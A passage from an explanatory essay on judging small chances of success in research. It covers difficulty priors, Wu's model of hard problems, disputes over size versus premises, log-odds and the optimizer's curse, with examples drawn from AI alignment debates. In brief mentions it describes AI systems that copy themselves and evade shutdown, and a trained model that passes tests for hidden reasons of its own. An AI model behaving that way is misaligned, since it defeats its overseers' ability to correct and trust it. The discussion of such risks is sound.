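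Effort also affects how many results a field produces. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagined a field with 100 problems, the easiest needing 1 unit of work and each of the others 5% more than the one before. Researchers cannot tell which are easy, so they work on all the unsolved problems equally. They solve none until they have done 100 units of work, enough to give each problem 1 unit. They have solved 16 after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. An outsider who compared two such fields, one after 90 units of work and the other after 2,000, would see 0 solved problems in the first and 81 in the second, though both fields started with the same set of problems.

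### When the model is a poor fit

The model is meant for people who know almost nothing about a problem, and people often know more than that. If success requires both an unpredictable discovery and a routine task that takes 1,000 units, the chance of success before 1,000 units is zero, and failure up to that point is no evidence. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the probability of success spikes at that point. People can also sometimes see that a solution is not close. Nobody knows how hard fusion power is, but Cotton-Barratt was confident that an extra $100 today would not solve it today.

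A commenter on a later post about the model gave the example of Covid vaccines. Although nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have got one to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

The assumption that a problem is either solved or not also fits poorly with a programme that has several steps. An observer can apply the model to each step, but Cotton-Barratt warned that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty. The effort spent on the other parts is then a poor guide to how long the whole will take.

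### Do some problems respond far less to effort than others?

The Covid example was a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post defines tractability as the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as typical. Problems ten times as tractable, which would be nearly certain to be solved with the next doubling, are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. The post argues that most problems solvable in principle would have a better chance than that. For instance, with 1,000 times the resources, people would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. Most problems are therefore between a tenth and ten times as tractable as the typical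 one, which is a 100-fold range.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem known to be solvable has a 1% chance of being solved per doubling of effort only if its difficulty could lie anywhere across thirty powers of ten. Few people are that uncertain about a problem they are considering working on. But the limit of 100 applies only to doublings. The value of an extra unit of effort can vary far more, because a doubling may take 10 units in one field and 100,000 in another.

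In the comments, a defender of the post described a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. The defender thought the student probably still had a more than 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since they might find a trick. Someone replied that less than 1% was reasonable if the student had already tried every tool they knew. The defender eventually decided that the answer partly depended on whether the student could learn new material. Alignment researchers can, which favours the more hopeful answer.

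The post allows for exceptions, because a problem may be impossible or there may be no plan of attack. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Another commenter added that an unusually neglected problem is more likely to have such a barrier. Neglect therefore makes a lack of results less damaging to an estimate of the chance of success, but it may also be a sign that people looked at the problem and saw nothing to try.

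### If the goal might be impossible

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the problem has a solution. To drop the assumption, suppose there is a 20% chance that the goal is impossible, and an 80% chance that its difficulty is between 10 and 1,000,000 units as before. Researchers spend 1,000 units, two of the five powers of ten, without success. This was certain to happen if the goal is impossible and had a 60% chance if it is possible, so the probability that it is impossible becomes

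0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 29%

The same calculation for other amounts of effort gives:

| Units spent without success | Chance that the goal is impossible | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 24% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 9.3% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 13% |

Suppose two teams have failed to solve different problems of this kind, one after 100 units of effort and the other after 10,000. The second team's failure is stronger evidence that its goal is impossible, so the probability that the goal is impossible is 38% for the second team and 24% for the first. A further 100 units of effort would give the first team a 5.7% chance of success and the second about 0.13%.

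The sooner people expected to reach a goal if it was possible, the more quickly failure makes it look impossible. If the difficulty had an upper limit of 10,000 units instead of 1,000,000, spending 1,000 units without success would raise the probability that the goal is impossible from 20% to 43%.

Davidson gave a more extreme example in replying to comments on the AGI report for Open Philanthropy. In it, someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year. By 2020, according to Davidson, their probability that AGI is impossible has risen to 92%. The formula actually gives about 94%, because 64 failures in a row had only a 1 in 65 chance under Laplace's rule. If they had started with a 1/100 chance for the first year instead of 50%, 64 years without AGI would have raised their probability that it is impossible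 from 20% to only 29%.

The person who began with more hope for AGI also ends up with a lower chance of AGI by 2036, 1.6% compared with the other person's 6.3%. In the full report's intermediate case, a first-year chance of 1/10 raises the 20% to 67%. Davidson found such large changes implausible and took them as a strong reason to start below 1/20. Anyone who argues that a goal must be impossible because decades of work have failed should therefore say how soon they would have expected the work to succeed.

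This need not complicate a decision about what to do next. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if a goal has probability p of being possible, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the goal were certainly possible. An observer can use today's estimate of p and revise it later.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an approach has not succeeded yet, it may be flawed, or it may be valid and the problem hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) built an economic model of someone who cannot tell which. At any time they can pay a fixed cost to think of a new approach, or work on the ones they have. Each approach is either flawed and never succeeds, or valid and succeeds at a random time, which tends to come sooner if the problem is easy. The difficulty is the same for all approaches.

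If the person knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good and start another, because failure on the second approach is no evidence about the first. If they don't know how hard the problem is, the best plan includes returning to approaches they have dropped.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes an average of half a unit of work on an easy problem and one unit on a hard one. The best plan is to spend 1.06 units on one approach and then 1.06 on a second. If neither has succeeded, the plan is to split time between the two briefly before starting a third.

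Wu's formulas give the following figures for this example:

| | After the first approach fails | After the second fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 41% | 43% |
| Expected rate of success on the first approach | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected rate of success on a new approach | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The failure of the second approach makes the first more likely to be valid, because the difficulty of the problem now better explains why the first has not worked. But if the first approach is valid, it will probably take longer to work, and its expected rate of success falls slightly. Wu shows that this rate always falls when another approach fails. The person goes back to the first approach because the prospects of a new one have fallen by more, and starting a new one takes resources.

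The way people divide their effort also matters. If they spend 5.3 units on a single approach and fail, the chance that the problem is hard is 50.4%, almost the same as before, because the approach is probably flawed and work on a flawed approach provides no evidence about difficulty. If they divide the same 5.3 units equally among five approaches and all five fail, the chance rises to 88%. So if most of the work in a field went into one idea, someone who counts the total researcher-years will overestimate how much evidence the field's failures provide.

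Wu also found that the person never stops trying new approaches if even hard problems are solvable, but eventually stops if hard problems are impossible.

Applied to alignment, this model suggests that failed attempts at mindless methods should also lower hopes for mindful ones, since the attempts may have failed partly because alignment is hard. It also suggests that researchers who then tried mindful methods and failed might have reason to return to the mindless ones. But Worley had specific arguments for blaming the methods. If behavioural methods fail because of Goodhart's curse, their failure is weaker evidence of how hard alignment is by other means.

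### How much work had philosophical methods received by 2018?

Neither Worley nor cousin_it estimated how much work had gone into either class. Worley's draft cites two papers as examples of philosophical methods, but if cousin_it was right that both work without a mind, the draft contains no real examples. Worley also told cousin_it that future papers would further discuss methods that depend more explicitly on a mind, so much of the case for those methods had not yet been made.

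A comment on *Autopoietic systems and difficulty of AGI alignment*, an Alignment Forum post from the same period, lists some ways people might solve alignment: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach, the approach of a researcher the commenter calls Paul, inferring goals from behaviour, training AI to imitate people, and emulating a whole brain. Only brain emulation is an obvious candidate for involving a mind, and even an emulation might work as a copy of human behaviour without having a mind.

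The mindful class had therefore probably received very little work. If its difficulty was between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and people had spent fewer than 10 on it, the lack of results should not have lowered anyone's estimate at all. In that case, Cousin_it's comparison depends almost entirely on the progress researchers had made on mindless AI.

The lack of ideas counts for more than the lack of results, because thinking of something to try takes much less work than making it succeed. Suppose that a few weeks' thought would suggest a first experiment for half of the classes that will succeed and a fifth of those that will fail. If people think for that long and find no experiment, the odds of success are multiplied by 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Cousin_it, who followed alignment research, said at the start of the thread that they knew of no idea that would apply only to AIs with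 minds. That was better evidence against Worley than the absence of finished steps. But one person's failure to think of an example is still fairly weak evidence, particularly if they hadn't looked for long.

### Is training on written values a philosophical method?

In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. The constitution sets out values for the models and explains the reasons for them. This sounds like an example of Worley's philosophical methods, since those were meant to work on an AI's values.

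But Worley's definition also requires such methods to depend on a mind. Training a model on a text adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the text better, and this calculation is the same whether or not the network has a mind. By Worley's definition, the training is therefore an algorithmic or behavioural method, even if the text is about values. Cousin_it had made the same point about de Blanc and Armstrong, whose "values" were mathematical functions. If the training rewards answers that a judge considers faithful to the text, it also optimises a measure of good values, so Worley's own objection from Goodhart's curse applies to it.

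Worley could reply that a model which grasps a reason and applies it to a new case already has a mind. In the 2018 thread, Worley took having a mind to mean having intentional states, meaning mental states about something, such as beliefs and wishes. But successful training would not show that the model had such states. If a mindless network could learn to produce the same answers, its training would appear equally successful.

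Good answers may not even show that the model has acquired the values in its constitution. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the concern that machine learning gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training but could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Such a model might follow its constitution in every test for reasons unrelated to the ones written there.

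Whether Anthropic's training counts as a philosophical method determines what we can infer from the record of such methods. If philosophical methods include any method that teaches values through reasons, people have done real work on them since 2018, and both their successes and their failures now count as evidence. If they include only methods that need a mind, Anthropic's training is not an example, and the lack of results is still weak evidence. A defender of philosophical methods cannot credit them with this training's successes and then excuse their other failures by saying that nobody has tried them.

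## Disputes over size and disputes over a false premise

Two people can agree that a programme has one chance in ten thousand and still disagree about nearly everything that produced the figure. To see how, split the chance of success S by a premise Q:

P(S) = P(Q) × P(S | Q) + P(not Q) × P(S | not Q)

Suppose programme B can succeed only if future AI systems hold their values in a form that researchers can find and edit. Call that premise Q. If Q is false, the programme fails, so the second half of the sum is zero. An advocate gives Q a 50% chance of being true and the programme a 2% chance of succeeding if it is, so the overall chance of success is 1%. Three critics, Sam, Petra and Mia, each put the overall chance at 0.01%.

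| | Chance that Q is true | Chance of success if Q is true | Overall chance now | Overall chance if researchers establish Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 50% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Sam | 50% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Petra | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Mia | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Sam and the advocate have a size dispute, meaning that they accept the same premises but disagree about how large a probability is. Petra and the advocate have a premise dispute, meaning that they disagree about whether a claim the estimate depends on is true. Mia's disagreement is partly of each kind. If researchers establish Q, Petra will agree with the advocate's estimate of 2%, while Sam's estimate will still be a hundred times lower.

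Weaker evidence also separates them. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if Q is true as if it is false. The advocate's estimate rises to 1.8%, Sam's to 0.018% and Petra's to about 0.1%. Sam's estimate has not quite doubled, while Petra's has grown almost tenfold.

People can also disagree about whether success needs Q. Suppose the programme has a fallback with a 0.5% chance of working if Q is false. The advocate's total chance of success is then 1.25% and Petra's is 0.51%. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2.5, although neither has changed their mind about Q.

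### Four tests

People in an argument seldom supply a table like this, but a few questions can recover most of it.

The simplest test is to grant the premise for the sake of argument and see whether the two sides still disagree. Doing so removes the disagreement with Petra completely and leaves the one with Sam unchanged. Both sides should also say how likely they think the premise is, because granting a premise can remove a disagreement even when both sides already agreed on how likely it was.

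Another test is to change the advocate's number and see whether the objection survives. If the advocate cut the 2% to 0.2%, Sam's objection would be much weaker, and a second tenfold cut would remove it. Petra would still object even though her total now matched the advocate's, because she would think the advocate was wrong about Q and had reached the right answer by accident.

The critic can also ask the advocate to withdraw a cited example. If the advocate's estimate doesn't change, the example was only an illustration, and the advocate should say what the estimate is based on. If the estimate drops, the example was evidence, and the two have reason to argue about whether it was good evidence.

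Finally, each side can say what would change its mind. Petra would probably name an experiment on how AI systems hold their values, and Sam would name progress on the programme's steps. If neither thinks the other's evidence matters, they could both get the evidence they asked for and still disagree as much as before.

### Objections to the evidence

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red, so you believe it is red. If the painter tells you it is white, you have a reason to believe it isn't red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you instead notice a red lamp shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall's red appearance is now weak evidence of its colour, but the wall may still be red.

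An undercutting objection, like the red lamp, challenges the support that evidence gives a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. Suppose the advocate originally gave Q a 20% chance, then read a paper whose results are four times as likely if Q is true as if it is false. That raised the advocate's estimate to 50% for Q and 1% for the programme. If a critic shows that the results would have been the same whether or not Q is true, the estimates return to 20% and 0.4%. If the critic instead accepts the paper but presents new evidence that is ten times as likely if Q is false, they fall to 9% and 0.18%.

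An undercutting objection can therefore lower an estimate only to what it was before the evidence came in. A critic who wants it lower still needs evidence against the claim. An advocate whose evidence has been undercut can't keep the higher estimate just because nobody has shown the claim to be false.

### Disputes about words

Some disputes about a premise disappear when the two sides notice that they are using a word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this in *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the suspect word and look for a remaining disagreement whose resolution would at least partly settle the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal, though Chalmers allows for exceptions, such as when the language has too few other words to state the disagreement.

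Two people arguing about free will, for example, may find that they agree on how far people are morally responsible for what they do and disagree only on whether that much responsibility is enough for "free will".

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal seems important because the right thing to do with such a dispute is to declare it over. Chalmers warns that words sometimes matter, because what a term should cover can be a serious practical question. Whether training on written values is a "philosophical method" is one such question.

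### What kind of dispute was it in 2018?

When cousin_it objected that the papers by de Blanc and Armstrong allow for systems without minds, Worley took the objection as a disagreement about the order of magnitude of some probabilities. The tests suggest that Worley mostly misread it.

Cousin_it's objection was undercutting, because it denied that the papers support the claim Worley cited them for. Cousin_it was right about this, since even a simple program can have what de Blanc calls an "ontology". The objection would also hold if Worley had given philosophical methods a tenth or ten times the chance, because the papers would be just as poor as examples.

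If cousin_it's objection is right, the papers' techniques are more likely to work. Suppose an AGI has a 50% chance of having a mind, and such a technique has a 2% chance of success if it does. If the technique needs a mind, its overall chance is 1%. If it doesn't, as cousin_it claims, its chance is 2% whether or not the AGI has a mind. But the objection still weakens Worley's argument, because techniques that don't need a mind are no longer a reason to assume that AGI has one.

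Worley's denial that the rest of the post failed was better supported. The post's case against mindless methods came from Goodhart's curse and the history of symbolic AI, so it doesn't depend on either paper. The post lost its only examples of a method that needs a mind, but such methods might still exist. Cousin_it then claimed that there seemed to be no evidence that they are possible, which was a fair comment on the post but did not show that they are impossible.

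Still, the argument depended on the proposition that some techniques work only on systems with minds, which could be false. If no such technique exists, the chance that one will align an AGI is zero, whatever the prior for a class of techniques. Cousin_it had shown only that the post gave no support for this proposition, not that the proposition was false.

Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that an AGI without a mind might have to build a full model of a human mind to learn what people value, and so become partly mental itself. Worley welcomed this as an alternative way to argue for AGI with minds. The argument doesn't depend on the two papers, so cousin_it's objection doesn't apply to it. But it supports only the claim that AGI will have a mind, and the post also needed a method that makes use of one.

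Part of the argument was about words. Worley held that ontology and values exist only in minds, while cousin_it was happy to call a glider-hunting machine's map of its grid an ontology. Without those words, they could have agreed that the machine has internal states that match the grid, searches for a certain pattern, and understands nothing. They would still have disagreed about whether to treat a mindless system as if it had values. Worley thought this was a mistake because people would then be working on their own picture of the system, which may differ from what the system does. Researchers could test whether a method fails for this reason by designing one around what a program's states seem to mean, then looking for cases where the program does something else.

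The comparison that Michaël Trazzi found unstated in the post, between the chances of philosophical and mindless methods, really did concern size. If philosophical methods fail without a mind, it comes out in their favour only when

P(mind) × P(success of philosophical methods | mind) > P(success of mindless methods)

In the invented example used earlier, philosophical methods have a 1% chance of success if AGI has a mind, and mindless methods have a 0.1% chance. Philosophical methods are then the better bet only if the chance that AGI has a mind is above 10%. The post acknowledged that assuming a mind is more dangerous the more likely it is that there isn't one. But Worley later told cousin_it that the probability for mindful techniques was the prior for any class of techniques. This leaves out the chance that AGI has a mind, which still has to be counted even if we suspend judgement on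 whether it will have one.

Trazzi also asked why a philosophical method that works on an AGI with a mind would be more likely to fail on a zombie AGI indistinguishable from it. The post had mentioned philosophical zombies, which are hypothetical beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Worley replied that the zombies only illustrated the argument, which did not depend on them. That reply passes the test of withdrawing the example, but it leaves Trazzi's question partly open, because the post still needed a reason to think that the methods would fail. Worley suggested a possible reason, that a zombie and a mind might match on everything people had observed so far and diverge later.

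By the end of the thread, Worley's diagnosis fitted better. Someone can argue from progress on individual steps, as cousin_it did in the last comment, while accepting that mindful techniques exist. Worley could have found out how much of the disagreement was of this kind by asking cousin_it to suppose that such techniques exist and then say which class was the better bet. Worley did ask a question close to this one, but cousin_it didn't answer it.

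### An eight-week attempt to find the source of a disagreement

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people apply tests much like these to a far larger disagreement, over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

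The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the public and political response to AI as their reason, rather than anything a sceptic had told them. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

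The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. Some of the median answers were:

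| Event | Chance it happens (worried / sceptical) | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
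| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.00% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not describe any one person's views, but the rows still allow a rough split by premise. The worried group's probability that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities was 25%, which was 25 times the sceptics' figure. If the typical sceptic adopted that 25% and changed nothing else, the sceptic's estimate of the risk would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.10%, or about 0.33%. The worried group's estimate would still be more than 70 times higher. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how dangerous AI would be, whether or not evaluators found those abilities.

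This was nevertheless one of the best cruxes in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every worried participant with every sceptic and reported one pair in detail, whom they called Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.20%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, which would widen the gap between them in percentage points. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would barely move. Allowing for how likely each answer was, the researchers expected the question to remove about 5% of the pair's disagreement. Nearly all of that would come from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

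Under the first test, a disagreement about whether a premise matters can look like a dispute over whether it is true. The in-principle solution to alignment is an example. Both groups gave it a 5% chance, but granting it would lower the worried group's estimate to 2% and leave the typical sceptic's unchanged. That would cut the gap between them from 250-fold to 20-fold, even though they agreed on how likely the solution was.

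To illustrate a near-perfect crux, Rosenberg and colleagues invented two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the risk of extinction is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. They agree that the risk would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree almost completely once they know whether it happened. The real participants disagreed about how growth would affect the risk. Ten thought very fast growth by 2070 would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

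Changing the question narrowed the gap more than any of the cruxes did. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The worried group put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at 35% and the sceptics put it at 7.6%, but over the next thousand years the figures were 40% and 30%. The typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic expected it by 2450. So a good part of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they differed on how soon that would lead to AI taking over from people.

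The remaining disagreement was partly about evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see real AI systems behave dangerously. This objection undercuts a whole type of argument, so no single crux could settle it. Commenters on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, discussed the objection. One suggested that worried people have to use long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. A third proposed checking whether the worried group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, that would look like special pleading.

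The sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the worried participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the worried group's case, they covered most of its arguments but left this one out.

The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common this pattern is. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the crux questions, and better questions might have explained more. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could explain much of the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

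### Does every dispute come down to size?

Someone could reply that a premise is just another claim with a probability. Petra gives Q a 0.5% chance and the advocate gives it 50%, so they too disagree about the size of a number. On this view, every objection is about likelihoods, so Worley was right to treat cousin_it's objection that way.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it ignores how the arithmetic should affect what people do next. Suppose the programme is worth funding if it has at least a 0.5% chance of success, and a cheap experiment would settle whether Q is true. Sam gives the programme only a 0.02% chance even if Q is true, so for Sam the experiment is useless. Petra sees one chance in 200 that the experiment will show the programme is worth funding. Sam and Petra should therefore give different answers about whether to run the experiment, even though they give the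 programme the same overall chance of success. The advocate would already fund the programme, but sees an even chance that the experiment will save the money.

Some premises are also much easier to settle than they seem when expressed as probabilities. Anyone can check whether de Blanc's definitions mention a mind by reading them. Someone who hasn't read them might reasonably say 50%, but after reading them they would give a figure close to 0 or 1, so there is little point in negotiating over it.

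Giving every premise one number also raises a more technical difficulty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that you know has a star on one side and could have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star, but if they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET suggests reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility.

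A Bayesian could still combine them. If each of the three doubtful sides has an even chance of having a star, the chance of rolling one is 2.5/6, or 42%. But no one could learn from that figure alone that turning the die over would be more useful than rolling it again. Similarly, if the evidence allows any probability from 5% to 95% that an AGI will have a mind, the comparison that Trazzi exposed could favour either side, since philosophical methods needed more than 10% to be the better choice. An advocate who reports only the midpoint hides that uncertainty.

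The reply does expose a real weakness in the distinction, because whether a dispute seems to be over size or over a premise depends on which premise people choose to ask about. Sam may give the programme 0.02% because Sam is 99% sure that it needs far more computing power than anyone will have. Without that belief, Sam would give the programme 2%, as the advocate does. Their dispute, which seemed to be purely over size, would then be over a premise about computing power that nobody had thought to ask about.

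Conversely, a critic can turn any size dispute into a premise dispute by choosing a premise such as "the approach is sound", which almost means that the programme will succeed. Granting that premise closes the gap between the two sides, but neither learns anything. The useful premises are those people can check before the programme is finished.

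## Comparing programmes whose chances are all small

Cousin_it thought that small probabilities were hard to tell apart and proposed looking at individual steps instead. This can work because we can rank two programmes without knowing the overall chance of either. Each overall chance is the product of the conditional chances of the steps, so if we divide one product by the other, any factor that appears in both cancels.

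Suppose programmes C and D each have four required steps:

| Step | Chance in C | Chance in D |
|---|---|---|
| Find a method that works on small AI systems | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Make it work on large ones | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Persuade AI companies to use it | Unknown | The same as for C |
| Keep it working as AI becomes more capable | Unknown | The same as for C |

C has a 10% chance of completing its first two steps and D has 6%, so C is 1.7 times as likely to succeed if the chance of completing the last two steps is the same for both programmes. If that chance is 10%, the totals are 1% and 0.6%. If it is 0.1%, the totals are 0.01% and 0.006%, and C is still 1.7 times as likely to succeed. So someone with no idea whether companies would adopt a new safety method can still rank the two programmes.

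A step cancels out of the comparison only if its conditional chance is the same in both programmes, and steps with the same name can have different chances. If D's method doubled the cost of running an AI system, companies would be less likely to use it. If they were half as likely to use D's method as C's, C would be 3.3 times as likely to succeed as D.

Cancelling also gives only the ratio of the programmes' chances. A funder who wants to know whether C is worth its cost, or whether it is better than a project without those last two steps, still needs C's overall chance of success.

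Methods for mindless and mindful AGI probably share some steps, such as persuading companies to adopt them. Once those shared steps cancel out, the comparison depends on whether AGI will have a mind, whether anyone can find a method that uses it, and whether the other methods can escape Goodhart's curse. Worley and cousin_it disagreed about these questions. Cancelling the shared steps showed which probabilities they needed to argue over, but didn't make those probabilities easier to estimate.

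### Differences, ratios and log-odds

A funder may also want to compare improvements, such as a project that would raise one programme's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and a project that would raise another's from 50% to 50.1%. One way to measure such changes is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

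| Change in the chance of success | Difference | New chance divided by old | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 2 | 1.0 bits |
| 50% to 50.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 1.002 | 0.006 bits |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1 percentage points | 1.001 | 1.0 bits |

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky argued that humanity would very probably fail to align AI, and that people should try to raise the log-odds of survival. Some readers wondered whether he was joking because of the date. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by the LessWrong user landfish, took most of his argument seriously.

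Yudkowsky's reason for using log-odds was partly about motivation. If the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it seems only to take it "from 0% to 0%", so the work feels pointless. In log-odds, the same doubling is a gain of one bit. Yudkowsky called this score "dignity". One commenter on landfish's post defended it as a more sensitive measure, since people who see a 0% chance of survival under either of two plans may still be able to tell which is more dignified.

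The objection to maximising log-odds is that a project's expected value depends on how much it raises the probability of success. If two problems are equally important, raising the chance of solving one from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth as much as raising the chance of solving the other from 50% to 50.1%. An increase from 50% to 60% is worth a hundred times as much, but someone maximising log-odds would choose the doubling from 0.1%, because it adds about 1 bit while the increase to 60% adds only 0.6.

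A person who maximised average log-odds would also make odd choices under uncertainty. Suppose one plan has a 0.4% chance of success, and another is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 0.9% chance, which makes its overall chance 0.5%. The second plan is better, but this person would pick the first, because the second plan's average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.3%. If they already had the second plan, they would also prefer not to find out which chance was the real one, because finding out would lower their expected score from the log-odds of 0.5% to those of 0.3%.

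Log-odds are more useful for dividing credit when many contributions each multiply the odds of success. Suppose nine teams each double the odds, starting from a 0.1% chance. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points, and the ninth raises the chance from 20% to 34%. Which team came ninth may be an accident, so it makes sense to credit each team equally, with one bit for its doubling. But if only one team will ever contribute, it adds just 0.1 percentage points, and a funder should value its work at that.

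Landfish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the talk of dying demotivating, and suggested "playing to your outs" instead. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, then plays as if they will draw one of them. Landfish thought it reasonable to work on one thing that has to go right, even if the others probably won't. Several commenters objected that card players know what is in their deck, while researchers don't know all the ways they could succeed. A comparison limited to known programmes may therefore leave out the best one.

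### Why the best-looking programme disappoints

Estimates of small chances are often wrong by a factor of several, so anyone who picks the programme with the highest estimate will probably overestimate its chance of success. Suppose ten programmes all have a 1% chance of success, and an observer estimates each with a typical error of a factor of three, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.33% and 3%. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the ten will typically be about 5%, because it is the one with the largest upward error. With two programmes the highest estimate will typically be about 1.8%, and with a hundred about 15%.

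Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value are right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

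The disappointment is smaller if one option really is better than the others, because then the highest estimate more often belongs to the best option. The original paper overstated how quickly it shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, traced the mistake to an error in their simulation and published new figures:

| Gap between one option's true value and the next, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected |
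|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Someone who usually chooses correctly can therefore still be too optimistic about what they have chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, likewise explains that a choice may be perfectly good even though its estimate is too high. A related effect in bidding for contracts is the winner's curse. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost, and so is likely to lose money on the job.

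Worley's draft cited Smith and Winkler's paper because Goodhart's curse combines the optimizer's curse with the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures. The same problem affects people who choose research programmes by their estimated chances. The effect was probably mild in Worley's comparison because there were only a few classes of methods to compare. It would matter more to a funder who read a hundred proposals and picked the most promising.

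Errors in steps that the programmes share don't cause the curse. If the observer is three times too optimistic about whether companies will adopt new safety methods, all ten estimates are three times too high, but their ranking doesn't change.

### Shrinking the estimates

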